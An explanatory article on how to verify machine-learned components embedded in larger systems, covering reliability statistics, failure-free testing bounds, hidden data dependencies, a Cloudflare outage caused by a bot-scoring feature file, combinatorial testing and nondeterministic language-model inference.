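# Verifying AI systems built into complex software

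## What does it mean to verify an AI system that is built into other software?

Verifying a system means showing that it meets its stated requirements. Engineers have done this for decades with the software in aircraft, medical devices and power stations. They write down what a program must do, then test and study the code until the evidence satisfies them or a regulator. Many such systems now contain a machine-learned model, a program whose behaviour comes mainly from numbers, called parameters, that a training process has fitted to example data. No programmer wrote the model's rules, and usually nobody can work them out by reading the parameters.

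A model of this kind seldom works alone. In a car or a grid control room, it receives data from other programs and sends its output to more programs or to people. The model is the AI component, and the software, hardware, data feeds and people around it make up the host system. Passengers and electricity customers depend on the two working together, so verifying the system takes more than a good test score for the model.

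### The basic terms, on a vaccine fridge

A program's specification is the written statement of what it must and must not do. For example, the specification for an alarm program on a clinic's vaccine fridge might require the alarm to sound when the temperature has stayed above 8 °C for ten minutes, and at no other time.

Verification is showing that the program does what that sentence requires. An engineer can test it by warming the sensor to 9 °C, waiting ten minutes and listening for the alarm. She could also analyse the code, or try to prove mathematically that it can't break the rule. Validation is showing that the sentence was the right one for a clinic. This one wasn't, because freezing ruins many vaccines and the specification has no rule about cold. The alarm can pass every test based on it while the stock sits at −3 °C. *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025),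 from the National Academies, a body that advises the US government on science, makes the same distinction between verification, which checks whether engineers built the system correctly, and validation, which checks whether they built the right system.

The operational profile is the kinds of input a system receives in real use and how often each occurs. Nurses open the fridge for a few seconds dozens of times a day, someone leaves the door ajar perhaps once a month, and the power fails about once a year. A tester who tries each case once covers the kinds of input but learns little about how many times the alarm will fail in a year, because that also depends on how often each case occurs.

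### Reading code and sampling a model

The alarm program might be ten lines long. A reviewer can find the line that compares the temperature with 8, check that the timer resets when the fridge cools, and match each line to a phrase in the specification. A test at 8.1 °C is also evidence about 25 °C, because she can see that the code treats the two alike. Large programs are far harder to check, and requirements in ordinary language are often imprecise. The National Academies' *Defense Software for a Contested Future* (2025) reports that complaint from specialists in formal methods. Even so, a reviewer can trace a requirement to the code that implements it.

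Now the clinic adds a camera and a learned model that should raise the alarm when the door is ajar. The model's code only multiplies and adds numbers, and no line in it corresponds to "ajar". As the National Academies committee on defense software explains, a large neural network's behaviour lies in parameters that can number in the billions, so an auditor can't judge its safety by reading the code. The requirement is also hard to write down. The National Academies committee on safety-critical systems points out that nobody has a clear way to specify, in terms a program could be checked against, that an image contains a car. In practice, a learned component's specification is its set of training examples, which is always incomplete because no one can collect every possible input. Inputs between the examples are covered only by an assumption of smoothness, that a picture halfway between two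 known pictures should get an answer halfway between theirs. But a tiny change in a neural network's input sometimes causes a large change in its output.

The committee's conclusion is that verification has to rely on testing. Engineers collect pictures that played no part in training, run the model on them and count the mistakes. The count gives a failure rate, the probability of failure per use, per hour or per mile, and the unit matters as much as the number. So does the operational profile. If a share p₁ of real inputs is of one kind, on which the model fails with probability f₁, and likewise for the other kinds, the overall failure rate is

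F = p₁f₁ + p₂f₂ + …

Suppose the door model is wrong on 1 in 1,000 daylight pictures and 40 in 1,000 dark ones. If 5% of pictures are dark, it is wrong on about 3 in 1,000 overall. If the clinic starts opening at night and 40% of pictures are dark, the error rate rises to about 17 in 1,000, even though the model hasn't changed. The National Academies committee describes a medical version of this problem, in which a team trains an imaging system on a university hospital's patients and another hospital then uses it on a very different mix of people, such as military veterans.

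A sample can also mislead because a model that has learned the wrong rule may still score well on it. The same committee mentions a model for telling bears from dogs that turned out to rely on snow in the background. Such a model scores well as long as the test pictures of bears also have snow in them.

### Three ways to build a model in

In a self-driving car, AI components turn signals from cameras and other sensors into a description of the road. The typical design that the National Academies committee reproduces has eight separate vision components. Their outputs go to modules that merge them and place the car on a map, then to planners that choose a path, then to a controller for steering and braking. A vision error can cause harm only through its effect on these later parts. If the vision system can't identify an object 100 metres ahead, the car can slow down and move closer, where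 the object may be recognisable. Designers therefore set an accuracy target for the vision component by weighing the cost of more data against the cost of handling errors elsewhere in the design. No one can judge whether the component is accurate enough without a description of the rest of the car.

A forecasting model in a control system has a narrower job, since its output is a number that other software uses. Zheng (2025), in *AI in Grid Operations and Planning*, reports that ISO New England, which runs the grid in the north-eastern United States, has forecast demand with neural networks for over 20 years. Its target error is 1.8% from October to May and 2.6% from June to August. A filtering model has a similar place in the system but flags or removes data. ERCOT, the Texas grid operator, describes one in *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025), a tool then in development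 to catch bad inputs to the program that sets real-time prices. Forecasts are probably the easiest kind of AI output to check, because the utility can compare its forecast for tomorrow with the actual demand by tomorrow night.

The newest form is the agent, an AI system that takes several steps towards a goal by using tools or other software. A language model produces text, and the host system carries out some of that text as commands, such as a database query or a change to a setting. The National Academies committee on defense software notes that agents can use tools or other agents to fetch information, check results and start actions. Each command changes what the model receives next, so testers have to examine sequences as well as single inputs, often against a specification that is a paragraph of ordinary English. With 20 permitted commands and a task of ten steps, there are about ten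 trillion possible sequences, not counting the different values each command can carry.

Any of these models can advise, meaning that a person must approve its output before anything happens, or act, meaning that the output takes effect without that approval. RAND's *AI and the Future of the U.S. Electric Grid* describes software that acts by automatically adjusting the heating and cooling of commercial buildings. When the AI advises, someone has to show that the person approving its outputs catches enough of the bad ones. When it acts, nobody checks the output first, so the host system has to limit the damage by itself. In practice, advice can take effect with almost no more scrutiny than action, since an operator with two minutes per decision and no reason to doubt the output will approve nearly everything.

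The design of the host system also determines how much harm a wrong output can do. ISON's *Artificial Intelligence in Power Systems* (2024), a brief from a meeting of grid operators, describes an Australian model that sets how much backup power to hold. The traditional rule is to hold enough to cover the loss of two large pieces of equipment, and the model's figure overrides it when the model estimates more uncertainty than the rule allows for. If the override works only in that direction, a bad estimate can waste money but can't reduce the backup below the level set by the traditional rule.

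### A utility that sets its reserve by forecast

This kind of backup power, called reserve, is capacity kept on standby for when demand is higher than planned or supply is lower than planned. Britain's grid operator, NESO, sizes its reserve from statistics on past generation and forecasting errors, according to its *Dynamic Reserve Setting innovation project seeks to reduce balancing costs*.

A utility might give this job to a learned model. Each afternoon the model makes a central forecast and a high forecast of demand for each hour of the next day. Demand should exceed the high forecast in only 1 hour out of 100. For 6 pm, the central forecast might be 5,000 megawatts (MW) and the high forecast 5,300 MW. Dispatch rules, which are ordinary code, schedule power stations to meet the central forecast and hold the 300 MW difference as reserve. An operator reviews the plan and can change it before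 the grid runs on it.

The utility is invented, but MISO, the grid operator that serves 45 million people in the central United States and Manitoba, does something similar. It uses machine learning to forecast the combined uncertainty from demand, wind and solar output, generator outages and other sources, then sets reserve requirements to match (Ghesmati, Tsai and Wang, *Dynamic Reserve*, 2026).

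At the invented utility, checking starts with the data feed. Weather forecasts and meter readings have to arrive on time, in the right units and for the right hour, and missing values have to be marked as missing rather than recorded as zero. ERCOT found that most pricing anomalies in its real-time market came from wrong input data, and that some problems could go unnoticed for more than six months. At MISO, software switches to another supplier of wind and solar forecasts when the current one's data are missing, unstable or poor. Campbell (2026), in *Operationalizing Uncertainty*, reports that this has in some cases avoided about 350 MW of error in the wind forecast. That is more than the invented utility's whole reserve, though MISO's grid is far larger.

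Verifying the model means checking that demand exceeds its high forecast in only about 1 hour in 100, or about 88 of the 8,760 hours in a year. An average error of 1.8%, or 90 MW on a 5,000 MW evening, is little evidence of this, since a model can be close on most days and 500 MW out on a few. Even if the count is exactly 88, those hours could all fall on hot summer evenings, when the reserve matters most, and demand would then exceed the forecast on those evenings far more often than 1 hour in 100. The utility would have to count separately for heatwaves, holidays and cold snaps, and some of those groups will contain very few hours.

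A reviewer can then check the dispatch rules in the old way, by comparing code with written requirements. She can check that the subtraction is right and that the reserve never goes negative. Whether 1 in 100 is the right risk to take is a matter for validation, and testing the code can't settle it. The choice of rule can change the result even when the model's output stays the same. MISO, for example, labels each day as low, medium or high in uncertainty. Campbell shows that on 16 March 2026 the model's output was medium for the hour of peak demand and high for nine other hours. A rule based only on the peak hour labels that day medium, while a rule that counts hours labels it high. MISO's final label was high. The utility might also add a fixed minimum reserve as a run-time guard, a simpler, checked component that overrides the AI component when a safety limit is near.

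The operator is a safeguard only if she can recognise a bad number. According to NESO, the control room in the British project insisted that any method for recommending reserve must come with an explanation of the level it recommends. Because an explanation can be persuasive but wrong, the utility would also want to test operators by slipping false forecasts into a training exercise and counting how many they reject in the time they would have in real operation.

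Finally, the grid has to deliver the 300 megawatts on the schedule, which means the power station must start and the lines must be able to carry its output to where people need it. MISO keeps a dashboard of generators at risk of failing to start, based on past performance and local temperature forecasts for the next seven days. The requirement here is the one customers care about, that the supply holds, and testing the forecasting model alone can't show that it does.

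### Where AI is already at work

In the power sector, most AI in operation predicts or sorts things. Besides the demand forecasts in New England, ERCOT runs models that forecast the charge in Texas batteries and the demand of large flexible users, from two hours to a week ahead. MISO uses its learned forecasts in production for one product, Short-Term Reserve, and is extending the method to others, according to Ghesmati and colleagues. WXXI News' *New York to begin monitoring utilities' use of AI* (2026) lists facility inspections, outage modelling and customer service among the growing uses. Wilden (2026), in *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI*, adds ranking maintenance work, and reports that outputs that utilities can't audit are holding back wider use. One expert told her that most utilities could not reconstruct what an AI system had read and done, or why.

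Language models and agents are at an earlier stage. According to Zheng, ISO New England was piloting a staff chatbot in October 2025 and was only exploring agents. ERCOT lists as a potential use a language model that would recommend emergency measures to operators, such as cutting off some customers to save the rest of the grid. The US Department of Energy's research awards of July 2026 include an agent-based engine for local distribution grids, according to POWER's *AI Is Usually Cast as a Grid Burden*. These are plans, with no operating record to learn from yet.

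The public evidence for other services is more general. In *Load-Bearing*, a Carnegie Endowment paper, Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) write that AI is becoming essential to the energy grid, safe transport and the protection of communications networks. They call for resilience measures before dependence sets in.

Regulators also lack information about AI use. According to WSHU's *Tong calls for review of AI use by CT utility companies* (2026), Connecticut's attorney general knows that the state's utilities use AI, but the extent is not public. He and the state's consumer counsel have petitioned the utility regulator for a review. New York's Public Service Commission voted in September 2026 to make utilities report on their AI twice a year and gave them 60 days to file the first reports.

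## How much testing would show that a serious failure is rare?

The clinic's door model fails often enough for a test to measure its error rate. If it makes 3 errors per 1,000 pictures, a test on 10,000 pictures should find about 30, and dividing the errors by the pictures gives an estimate of the rate. Serious failures in a well-built system are much rarer, so a tester usually sees none. A longer test without failures is stronger evidence that they are rare.

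Suppose a system fails with probability p on each use, and one use has no influence on the next. The chance that it gets through one test is 1 − p, and the chance that it gets through n tests is (1 − p)ⁿ. A tester who wants 95% confidence picks n so that a system with failure rate p would get through only 5% of the time. Writing α for that 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = α

When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so taking logarithms of both sides gives

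n ≈ ln(1/α) / p

Showing with 95% confidence that the probability of failure per test is below p takes about ln(20)/p, or 3/p, tests without a failure. For 99% confidence, it takes about 4.6/p. *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software* (Ladkin and Littlewood, 2015) tabulates the same multiples for hours of continuous running. If one failure occurs, the number of tests needed for 95% confidence rises to about 4.7/p.

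The 95% means that 19 out of 20 such tests would produce at least one failure if the system's failure rate were p. It is not the probability that this particular system's failure rate is below p, which also depends on how likely that was before testing.

To support a claim that a system fails less than once in 10,000 uses, a company needs about 30,000 failure-free tests. If people use the product 10 million times a day, a system right at that limit still fails 1,000 times a day. To support a claim of less than one failure a day, the company would need 30 million failure-free tests, equal to three days of use.

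### Flight software and the billion-hour requirement

Safety engineers often have to meet far stricter limits. Critical equipment in airliners must commonly have less than one catastrophic failure per billion hours. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, point out that this requirement is less extreme than it sounds. Over 30 years, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would still have about a 1 in 10 chance of at least one such failure, and each aircraft carries many critical systems.

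Showing that a system fails less than once in a billion hours would take about 3 billion hours of testing without a failure, or some 342,000 years on one unit. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, made the argument with a target ten times stricter, a one in a billion chance of failure during a whole ten-hour flight. They calculated that, at that failure rate, a tester should expect to wait 1.14 million years for a single failure with one unit on test, or 114 years with 10,000 units. They add that testers of such expensive systems can rarely afford more than ten.

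Engineers could also try to predict the failure rate by plotting how it falls as they repair faults and extending the line. Butler and Finelli tried this on data from an earlier experiment. In one program, the failure probability per input fell from 0.98 after the first repair to 0.0008 after the sixth. A flight program that handles ten inputs a second would need a probability of about 3 in a million billion. The fitted line reaches that level after 23 repairs, but finding the 23rd fault alone would take about a third of a million years, even if the trend held.

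Progress slows like this because the faults that cause frequent failures show up first, and the remaining faults are harder to find and contribute less to the failure rate. Littlewood and Strigini cite data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running.

Much of the difficulty comes from how often the software has to respond to input. Butler and Finelli's figure of 1.14 million years applies to a program that receives ten inputs a second. If a program receives one input a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, the same target needs only 1.3 years of testing. Butler and Finelli warn that this estimate is optimistic, because checking whether an answer is right often takes longer than producing it.

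### Counting miles instead of hours

*Driving to Safety*, a RAND study (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), applied this reasoning to self-driving cars. American drivers had about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. Dividing 3 by that rate gives 275 million miles, the distance self-driving cars would have to drive without a death to show that their rate is no higher. *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles* reports this figure from the study. A hundred cars averaging 25 miles an hour, day and night, would take twelve and a half years to drive that far.

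Reported injuries are far more common, at 77 per 100 million miles according to RAND, so the same fleet could drive the necessary 3.9 million miles in about two months. But a car that only matched human drivers would have a one-in-20 chance of driving that far without an injury, while a car ten times safer would have about a three-in-four chance. A system will therefore pass a failure-free test reliably only if its failure rate is far below the rate the test is meant to rule out.

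Showing that the cars are somewhat safer than human drivers takes even more driving. *Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) cites RAND's estimate that it would take 5 billion miles to show a 20% lower death rate. Over that distance, human drivers would have about 55 fatalities and the safer cars about 44, which is not a large difference given random variation. The paper criticises this calculation and similar ones from Mobileye and Volvo for using the bell-shaped normal distribution, which is inaccurate when crashes are few. It proposes a different method for records of zero to ten fatal crashes.

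### What has to be true for the bound to hold

The 3/p rule holds only if the tests are independent, the inputs follow the operational profile, and the system stays the same throughout.

Tests that resemble one another are not independent. If a tester takes 30,000 pictures from 300 short videos of the clinic door, the pictures from one video will mostly succeed or fail together. The evidence is then closer to that from 300 independent tests, and it supports a claim of at most 1 failure in 100 instead of 1 in 10,000. Similarly, a self-driving car may make several mistakes in a row when conditions change suddenly.

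Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, study this with a model based on the system's overall failure rate and the probability that a test fails if the previous one failed. If the two are equal, the tests are independent. If the second is 1, every test has the same result as the first. A system with a failure rate slightly above 1 in 10,000 then has a probability of just under 0.9999 of passing every test, however many the tester runs.

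An operating record can also mislead if its mix of inputs doesn't represent future use. Ladkin and Littlewood require the inputs in the record and in future use to have exactly the same distribution. For example, some critical software stops doing its normal job when a particular combination of inputs switches it into maintenance mode. If that combination never appears in the supplier's records but occasionally appears in a new customer's data, the software will occasionally fail for that customer, even if the inputs match the records in every other respect.

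A repair or an update breaks the third condition. A bad fix can make a program worse by any amount, so the conservative approach in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* (Littlewood, 2000) is to treat the repaired program as new and count only the failure-free running since the last fix. A company that replaces its model every month, and can't show that earlier evidence still applies, has a month to run the 3/p tests on each version.

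The tester also has to notice every failure. If the program that checks the answers misses half the wrong ones, 30,000 tests with no reported failures support a failure-rate limit of only 2 in 10,000. Reliable checking has become more important as computing has got cheaper. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), a look back at their earlier paper, Littlewood and Strigini write that engineers can now simulate very long tests. The doubt is then whether the simulator and the checking program can be trusted.

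### Starting from what engineers already believe

Kalra and Paddock's calculation ignores everything about a car except the miles it has driven. *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a December 2025 mailing-list post, objects that nobody would develop a vehicle without abundant precautions. It argues that the useful question is how much the driving adds to what engineers could already claim. It accepts that conditions never really stay constant, but still treats the idealised calculation as useful for showing how overoptimistic some claims are.

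Bayesian inference is the standard way to combine earlier evidence with test results. An assessor assigns a probability to each possible failure rate, which is her prior, and updates those probabilities as results come in. Littlewood and Strigini used this method to show how little an assessor who starts with no opinion can conclude from a clean record. After 1,000 hours without a failure, she should put the chance of a failure in the next 1,000 hours at 50%. She would need to observe a billion hours without a failure before giving the system an even chance of surviving another billion.

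A full prior is hard to justify because it assigns a probability to every range of failure rates, however narrow. Conservative Bayesian inference needs only the few probabilities that the assessor can defend. Many priors are consistent with those probabilities, and the method finds the one that leads to the least favourable conclusion.

Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, consider an assessor who is 75% confident that a system fails at most once in 100,000 demands and needs it to fail less than once in 10,000. For independent tests without a failure, the worst case puts the 75% at exactly 1 in 100,000. The remaining 25% goes just above 1 in 10,000, where a system is unacceptable but as hard as possible to catch. After n clean tests, the odds that the system is acceptable are roughly

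3 × e^(0.00009n)

These odds reach 19 to 1, a probability of 95%, after about 20,500 tests. Good evidence from before testing has cut the number needed by about a third from the simple bound's 30,000, although the 95% in that bound means something slightly different.

The method can also make the number much larger. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, begin with a uniform prior, which treats every failure rate from 0 to 1 as equally likely. With that prior, 4,602 failure-free demands are enough for 99% confidence that the next 46 will succeed. They then keep only three facts from the same prior:

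- a probability of one in a million that the failure rate is below 1 in a million;
- a probability of about 1 in 10,000 that it lies between 1 in a million and 1 in 10,000;
- a probability of 99.99% that it is higher than that.

The required number of failure-free demands rises from 4,602 under the uniform prior to 46,861. Two other claims, about the next 500 and the next 1,000 demands, also required 4,602 under the uniform prior. For these, the number rises to 49,322 and 51,882 respectively.

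The difference comes from how the remaining 99.99% of the probability is spread out. The uniform prior puts nearly all of it on systems that fail in, say, a tenth or a half of their uses, and a few hundred tests rule those out. When the assessor states only the total, the worst case can put all of it on a single failure rate. For the claim about the next 46 demands, the formula gives a rate of about 2.4 in 10,000, and a system with that rate has a one in three chance of passing 4,602 tests.

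So the tenfold rise reflects one set of beliefs. When Salako and Muhammad moved the upper cut-off from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 50,000 or 1 in 100,000, the number of tests needed fell to between about 39,000 and 44,000. Few assessors of a carefully built system would start out 99.99% sure that it fails more than once in 10,000 uses. But the comparison shows that a uniform prior, which seems to express ignorance, makes a strong and helpful assumption that a bad system will fail often enough to be easily detected.

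Doubts about whether failures are independent can even make additional clean tests lower confidence. Salako and Zhao modelled three hypothetical assessors with a 5% suspicion that failures cluster. Their worst-case confidence rose with the first clean tests, peaked, then fell towards zero as more followed. Even a very good system should fail eventually, so once a clean record is long enough, it is better explained by tests that are too easy or a checker that overlooks errors.

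The assessor's confidence doesn't fall in this way if she thinks the software may contain no faults. If she gives a 70% probability to that and 5% to failures clustering, her confidence levels off at about 93%. Salako and Zhao consider it reasonable to believe that a simple nuclear protection system may have no faults, but not a self-driving car, whose software relies on imperfect machine learning. For the cars, a few isolated failures can eventually support more confidence than none, because they show that the tests can reveal failures and that one failure doesn't always lead to another.

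### Evidence from design and past use

If testing can't show that a system meets the strictest reliability targets, the remaining confidence has to come from other sources. Littlewood and Strigini reviewed these sources in 1993 and reached a conclusion close to Butler and Finelli's. One source is the development process. Suppose a team's method has met an extreme reliability target in all n of its earlier projects. With no prior opinion of the method, the probability that it succeeds again is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten successes, there is still a 1 in 12 chance that the next system misses the target. Few teams have records good enough to prove that their first ten systems met it.

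Another approach is to have separate teams write several versions of a program and let the versions vote. If two versions each failed once in 10,000 uses and their failures were independent, both would fail together once in 100 million uses. Experiments have found a much smaller gain, partly because some inputs are hard for every team. Two vision models trained on similar pictures probably share weaknesses. Littlewood and Strigini found that combining a good development process with a long test that finds no failures justifies more confidence than either alone, but not dramatically more.

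They think the limit on how much reliability anyone can prove depends on the system and on the evidence engineers can gather about it. In 2011 they complained that other writers had credited them with fixed limits, such as 1 failure in 10,000 demands.

A long operating history is good evidence of reliability in a new use only if the new use resembles the old one, even though the history seems to offer far more hours than any test. Engineers call software with such a history "proven in use". Ladkin and Littlewood reject this claim in the case of a client with 100 million failure-free hours on an operating system, several times what the formula requires for the client's safety level. An operating system carries information from one moment to the next, so everything that happens between start-up and shutdown counts as one long input. The new use would have to produce the same mix of these long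 inputs. Software may also depend on its surroundings in ways that its operating history doesn't show. One developer assured assessors that a program made no use of satellite positioning signals, but the program soon stopped working properly when they switched on a jammer.

Operating history is better evidence for software that returns to the same starting state after every use, as many protection systems do. A model that labels one picture at a time and stores nothing comes close to this, unlike an agent that keeps notes from one task to the next. A company can also widen a product's use as its failure-free record grows, although its customers are then doing the testing.

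Testers can sometimes learn more from each test of a language model than whether the model failed. A model assigns probabilities to possible outputs, so a tester can estimate how likely a question was to produce a harmful answer even if it didn't produce one. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones et al., 2025) found that the highest of these probabilities grows predictably as the number of questions increases. Jones and colleagues used the trend from small tests to forecast behaviours, including help with dangerous chemical synthesis, over up to 1,000 times as many questions.

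This method improves on counting failures, because 10,000 harmless answers give a count of zero whether the riskiest question had a 1 in 10 or a 1 in a billion chance of producing a harmful one. It still extrapolates, like Butler and Finelli's fitted line. The tester has to name the harmful behaviour in advance, and the questions in the small test have to resemble the ones users will ask.

### Systems that need much less

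Many systems never have to meet a one-in-a-billion target, sometimes because other parts of the host system also protect against failure. The protection system at Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station, needed a failure probability of 1 in 10 million per demand. The software-based part had a target of only 1 in 1,000, and a separate hardwired system had a target of 1 in 10,000. If the two parts fail independently, meeting both targets achieves the required figure. About 3,000 failure-free demands would give 95% confidence that the software meets its target, which is a feasible amount of testing.

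Small programs can be tested more extensively. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, says that 4.61 million tests without a failure are enough for 99% confidence that the failure rate is at most 1 in a million. His automated setup for a control program in current use ran 320 tests a second on each processor core, so one core could finish in about four hours. This speed was possible because another program, built from a formal specification, checked every answer. A vision model has no such checker, and labeling 4.61 million pictures by hand at five seconds each would take about 6,400 hours.

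The utility that sets its reserve by forecast has an even looser requirement, since demand may exceed its model's high forecast in 1 hour out of 100. It can check this for the year as a whole by counting the hours in which demand exceeded the forecast. Heatwave evenings are harder to check because there are so few of them. To show that the model meets the requirement on those evenings, the utility would need at least 300 peak hours in which demand never exceeded the forecast. If the region has ten such evenings a year, with four peak hours each, that would take seven and a half years. Even then, the hours within one heatwave are far from independent, so they would provide less evidence than 300 independent hours.

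## Why can a tested AI component still fail inside a larger system?

Testing a whole system for long enough is expensive, so a company might prefer to test each component and calculate the reliability of the whole. If a system passes data through twelve components in a row, and each gives the right output 99.9% of the time, the whole chain should be right 0.999¹² of the time, or about 98.8%. That calculation assumes that the components fail independently and that each receives the same kinds of input inside the system as it did in its tests. Most of those inputs come from other components, so a change in one component can make another's tests irrelevant.

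### Dependencies that nobody wrote down

*Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems*, a 2015 paper by Sculley, Holt and colleagues at Google, gave an early description of this problem for learned models and called it "Changing Anything Changes Everything". Training fits the weights on a model's inputs together, so if the values of one input shift, the best weights for all the others may change too. Adding or removing an input can have the same effect, as can changing the training settings or how engineers select the data.

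Even correcting an error in a model's input can make the model fail. Sculley and colleagues describe a model that has learned to allow for a slight, long-standing error in an input. When the input's owner fixes the error without telling anyone, the model still adjusts for it, so its outputs go wrong.

Suppose the temperature feed at the invented utility that sets its reserve by forecast has always read 2 °C too high, and each extra degree adds 60 MW to summer demand. The weather company then fixes the feed, so a day that would have shown as 32 °C now shows as 30 °C. The model learned from the old readings, so it forecasts the demand that used to go with a reading of 30 °C, which is 120 MW too low. The high forecast falls by the same amount, leaving only 180 MW of the 300 MW reserve to cover forecasting errors. If those errors follow a bell curve, the chance that demand exceeds the high forecast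 rises from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 12. The weather company's tests would show an improvement, and the model would still pass any test on old data.

A similar problem arises when one model's output becomes another's input. If the utility needs a forecast for the coast alone, the quick solution is to train a small model that adjusts the regional forecast. The small model learns to cancel the regional model's errors on the coast. If engineers later fix those errors, the small model keeps correcting for them and makes the coastal forecast worse. Sculley and colleagues warn that when such corrections are stacked, improving any one model can make the whole system worse. They recommend training the original model to handle both cases, or building a separate one.

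The regional model's owner may not know that the coastal model exists. Teams often write predictions to a shared file or log, and other teams start using them without asking. Compilers can trace dependencies between pieces of code, but Sculley and colleagues found that tools for tracing data dependencies were far less common.

A backup can fail along with the component it checks if both rely on the same data. A utility might buy a second forecasting model to check the first. If the models failed independently, they would rarely fail at the same time. But if each model fails in 1 hour out of 1,000, and half of its failures come from bad data in a weather feed they share, both will be wrong in at least 1 hour out of 2,000. The two forecasts may agree during those hours, and an operator could take that as a sign that they are right.

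Finally, a system's own actions can change the data it receives. The clinic might save a picture of its fridge door only when the alarm sounds, because a nurse then walks over and can label it. Pictures of open doors that the model missed would never reach the training set, so retraining couldn't correct those mistakes. Sculley and colleagues suggest adding some randomness to the selection of training data, or keeping some data free from the model's influence.

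Feedback is harder to find when it passes through the outside world. If the utility publishes a high demand forecast for 6 pm, large customers may expect high prices and use less power. A model retrained on the lower demand will give a lower forecast next time, and the customers may not cut back. Tests on past data can't show this effect, because the customers in that data were reacting to a different forecast.

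### A bot filter that stopped web traffic

On 18 November 2025, an outage stopped most of the core traffic at Cloudflare, a company that carries traffic between websites and their visitors (Cloudflare, 2025). Its network uses a learned model to score every request on whether it comes from a bot (an automated program), and customers can block requests based on their scores. The model depends on a feature file, which lists the traits it uses to make its prediction. A database query creates a new file every five minutes, and the company quickly sends it to every machine on its network so that the model can keep up with new attacks.

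At 11:05 UTC, engineers changed the database's permissions so that users could see details of some underlying tables they could already access. The query for the feature file retrieved a table's columns without specifying a database. It had previously returned columns from only one database, but after the change it also returned the matching columns from the underlying tables, which filled the file with duplicates.

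The software that runs the model reserves memory for at most 200 features. That had seemed generous, since the model used about 60, but the new file went over the limit. (Cloudflare says the file doubled in size, which would give only about 120 features, and doesn't explain the difference.)

The effect depended on the version of the proxy, the program that handles customers' traffic. In the newer version, the code that checked the limit had no way to handle a file that exceeded it, so the program crashed and visitors saw error pages. The older version kept running but gave every request a score of zero. Customers who used the scores to block bots then blocked many real visitors, while customers who didn't use them noticed nothing.

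The first customer errors appeared at 11:28 according to the report's timeline, but at 11:20 according to its text. An automated test detected the problem at 11:31, but finding the cause took much longer. Engineers were updating the database one part at a time, so the query produced a good or a bad file depending on which part it ran on. The network recovered and failed again as the files changed. By coincidence, the company's status page, which runs on another company's equipment, also went down, and engineers suspected an attack.

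At 13:05 they reduced the damage by moving two services to an earlier version of the proxy. At 14:24 they stopped producing new feature files, and by 14:30 they had restored most traffic by distributing an old file. The last services recovered at 17:06.

Nobody had changed the model, and a test of its accuracy would probably have given the same result as the day before. The permission change did what its engineers wanted, the query returned every column that matched, and the memory limit rejected a file that was too long. But the whole system depended on the query finding only one database, and it now found more than one. As a result, an automatically distributed file crashed the software that read it, as a faulty CrowdStrike update had done on Windows computers in 2024.

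### Counting the combinations

An engineer who had run the query under the new permissions and loaded the file into the newer proxy would probably have found the fault. But large systems have far too many combinations for anyone to try them all. If a system has twelve components, and each exists in five versions, the number of possible configurations is

5¹² = 244,140,625

Testing one configuration a minute would take 464 years.

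A common compromise is to test every pair of versions. There are 12 × 11 / 2 = 66 ways to choose two components, and each choice gives 5 × 5 = 25 pairs of versions, so the tests have to cover 66 × 25 = 1,650 pairs. Each test runs one complete configuration, which contains 66 of those pairs, so the tester needs at least 1,650 / 66 = 25 tests. To finish in exactly 25, she would have to cover every pair exactly once, which is impossible with more than six components of five versions each. Twelve components need somewhat more tests, but still very few compared with the 244 million possible configurations.

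Past failures partly support this approach. NIST, the US standards institute, reports that one or two factors caused most of the failures in the applications it examined, and that progressively fewer failures involved three or more. It warns that testing only pairs of factors is not enough. NIST's *Combinatorial testing* adds that nobody has found a failure involving more than six factors, so tests that cover every combination of five or six are close to exhaustive.

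The system with twelve components has 27,500 combinations of three versions, and 25 tests can cover at most 5,500 of them. If a failure occurs only when three particular versions are used together, the tests have at best a 1 in 5 chance of including that combination. Covering every combination of three takes at least 125 tests, and covering every combination of six takes at least 15,625.

Testers can also miss a failure that involves only two factors if one of them isn't on their list. The Cloudflare crash needed a changed permission and a proxy that couldn't handle a long file, so a test plan that varied software versions but not permissions would have missed it. Forgotten code also rarely appears on such a list. Sculley and colleagues mention Knight Capital, a trading firm that lost $465 million in 45 minutes, apparently because obsolete experimental code behaved unexpectedly.

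### The same prompt, 80 different answers

These counts assume that a configuration that passes a test once will pass it again, but a language model on a shared server may fail a test it passed before. The model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It assigns a probability to each possible next token, and the software normally picks one at random according to those probabilities. At a setting called temperature zero, the software always picks the most probable token, so the same prompt should always produce the same answer.

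*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published by Thinking Machines Lab in September 2025, reports the results of asking a Qwen model about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature zero. The model gave 80 different answers, and the most common one appeared only 78 times. All the answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 gave it as "New York City". Each token influences the ones after it, so small differences like this one lead to more later in the text.

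The differences come from rounding. Computers store only a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add numbers can change the total. For example, adding 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracting 10²⁰ gives 0, because the 0.1 is lost in rounding, but subtracting 10²⁰ from itself first and then adding 0.1 gives 0.1. To save time, a server processes requests in batches, and may add numbers in a different order when the batch size changes. If two tokens are almost equally probable, a tiny rounding difference can change which one ranks higher.

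Thinking Machines Lab shows that an AI server can give different outputs for the same request mainly because the number of other people using it varies. An individual user can't see or control that number. When the server receives exactly the same set of requests, it produces the same outputs. A popular explanation is that the chip's many processors finish their work in an unpredictable order, but one large multiplication repeated 1,000 times on the same chip gave the same result every time.

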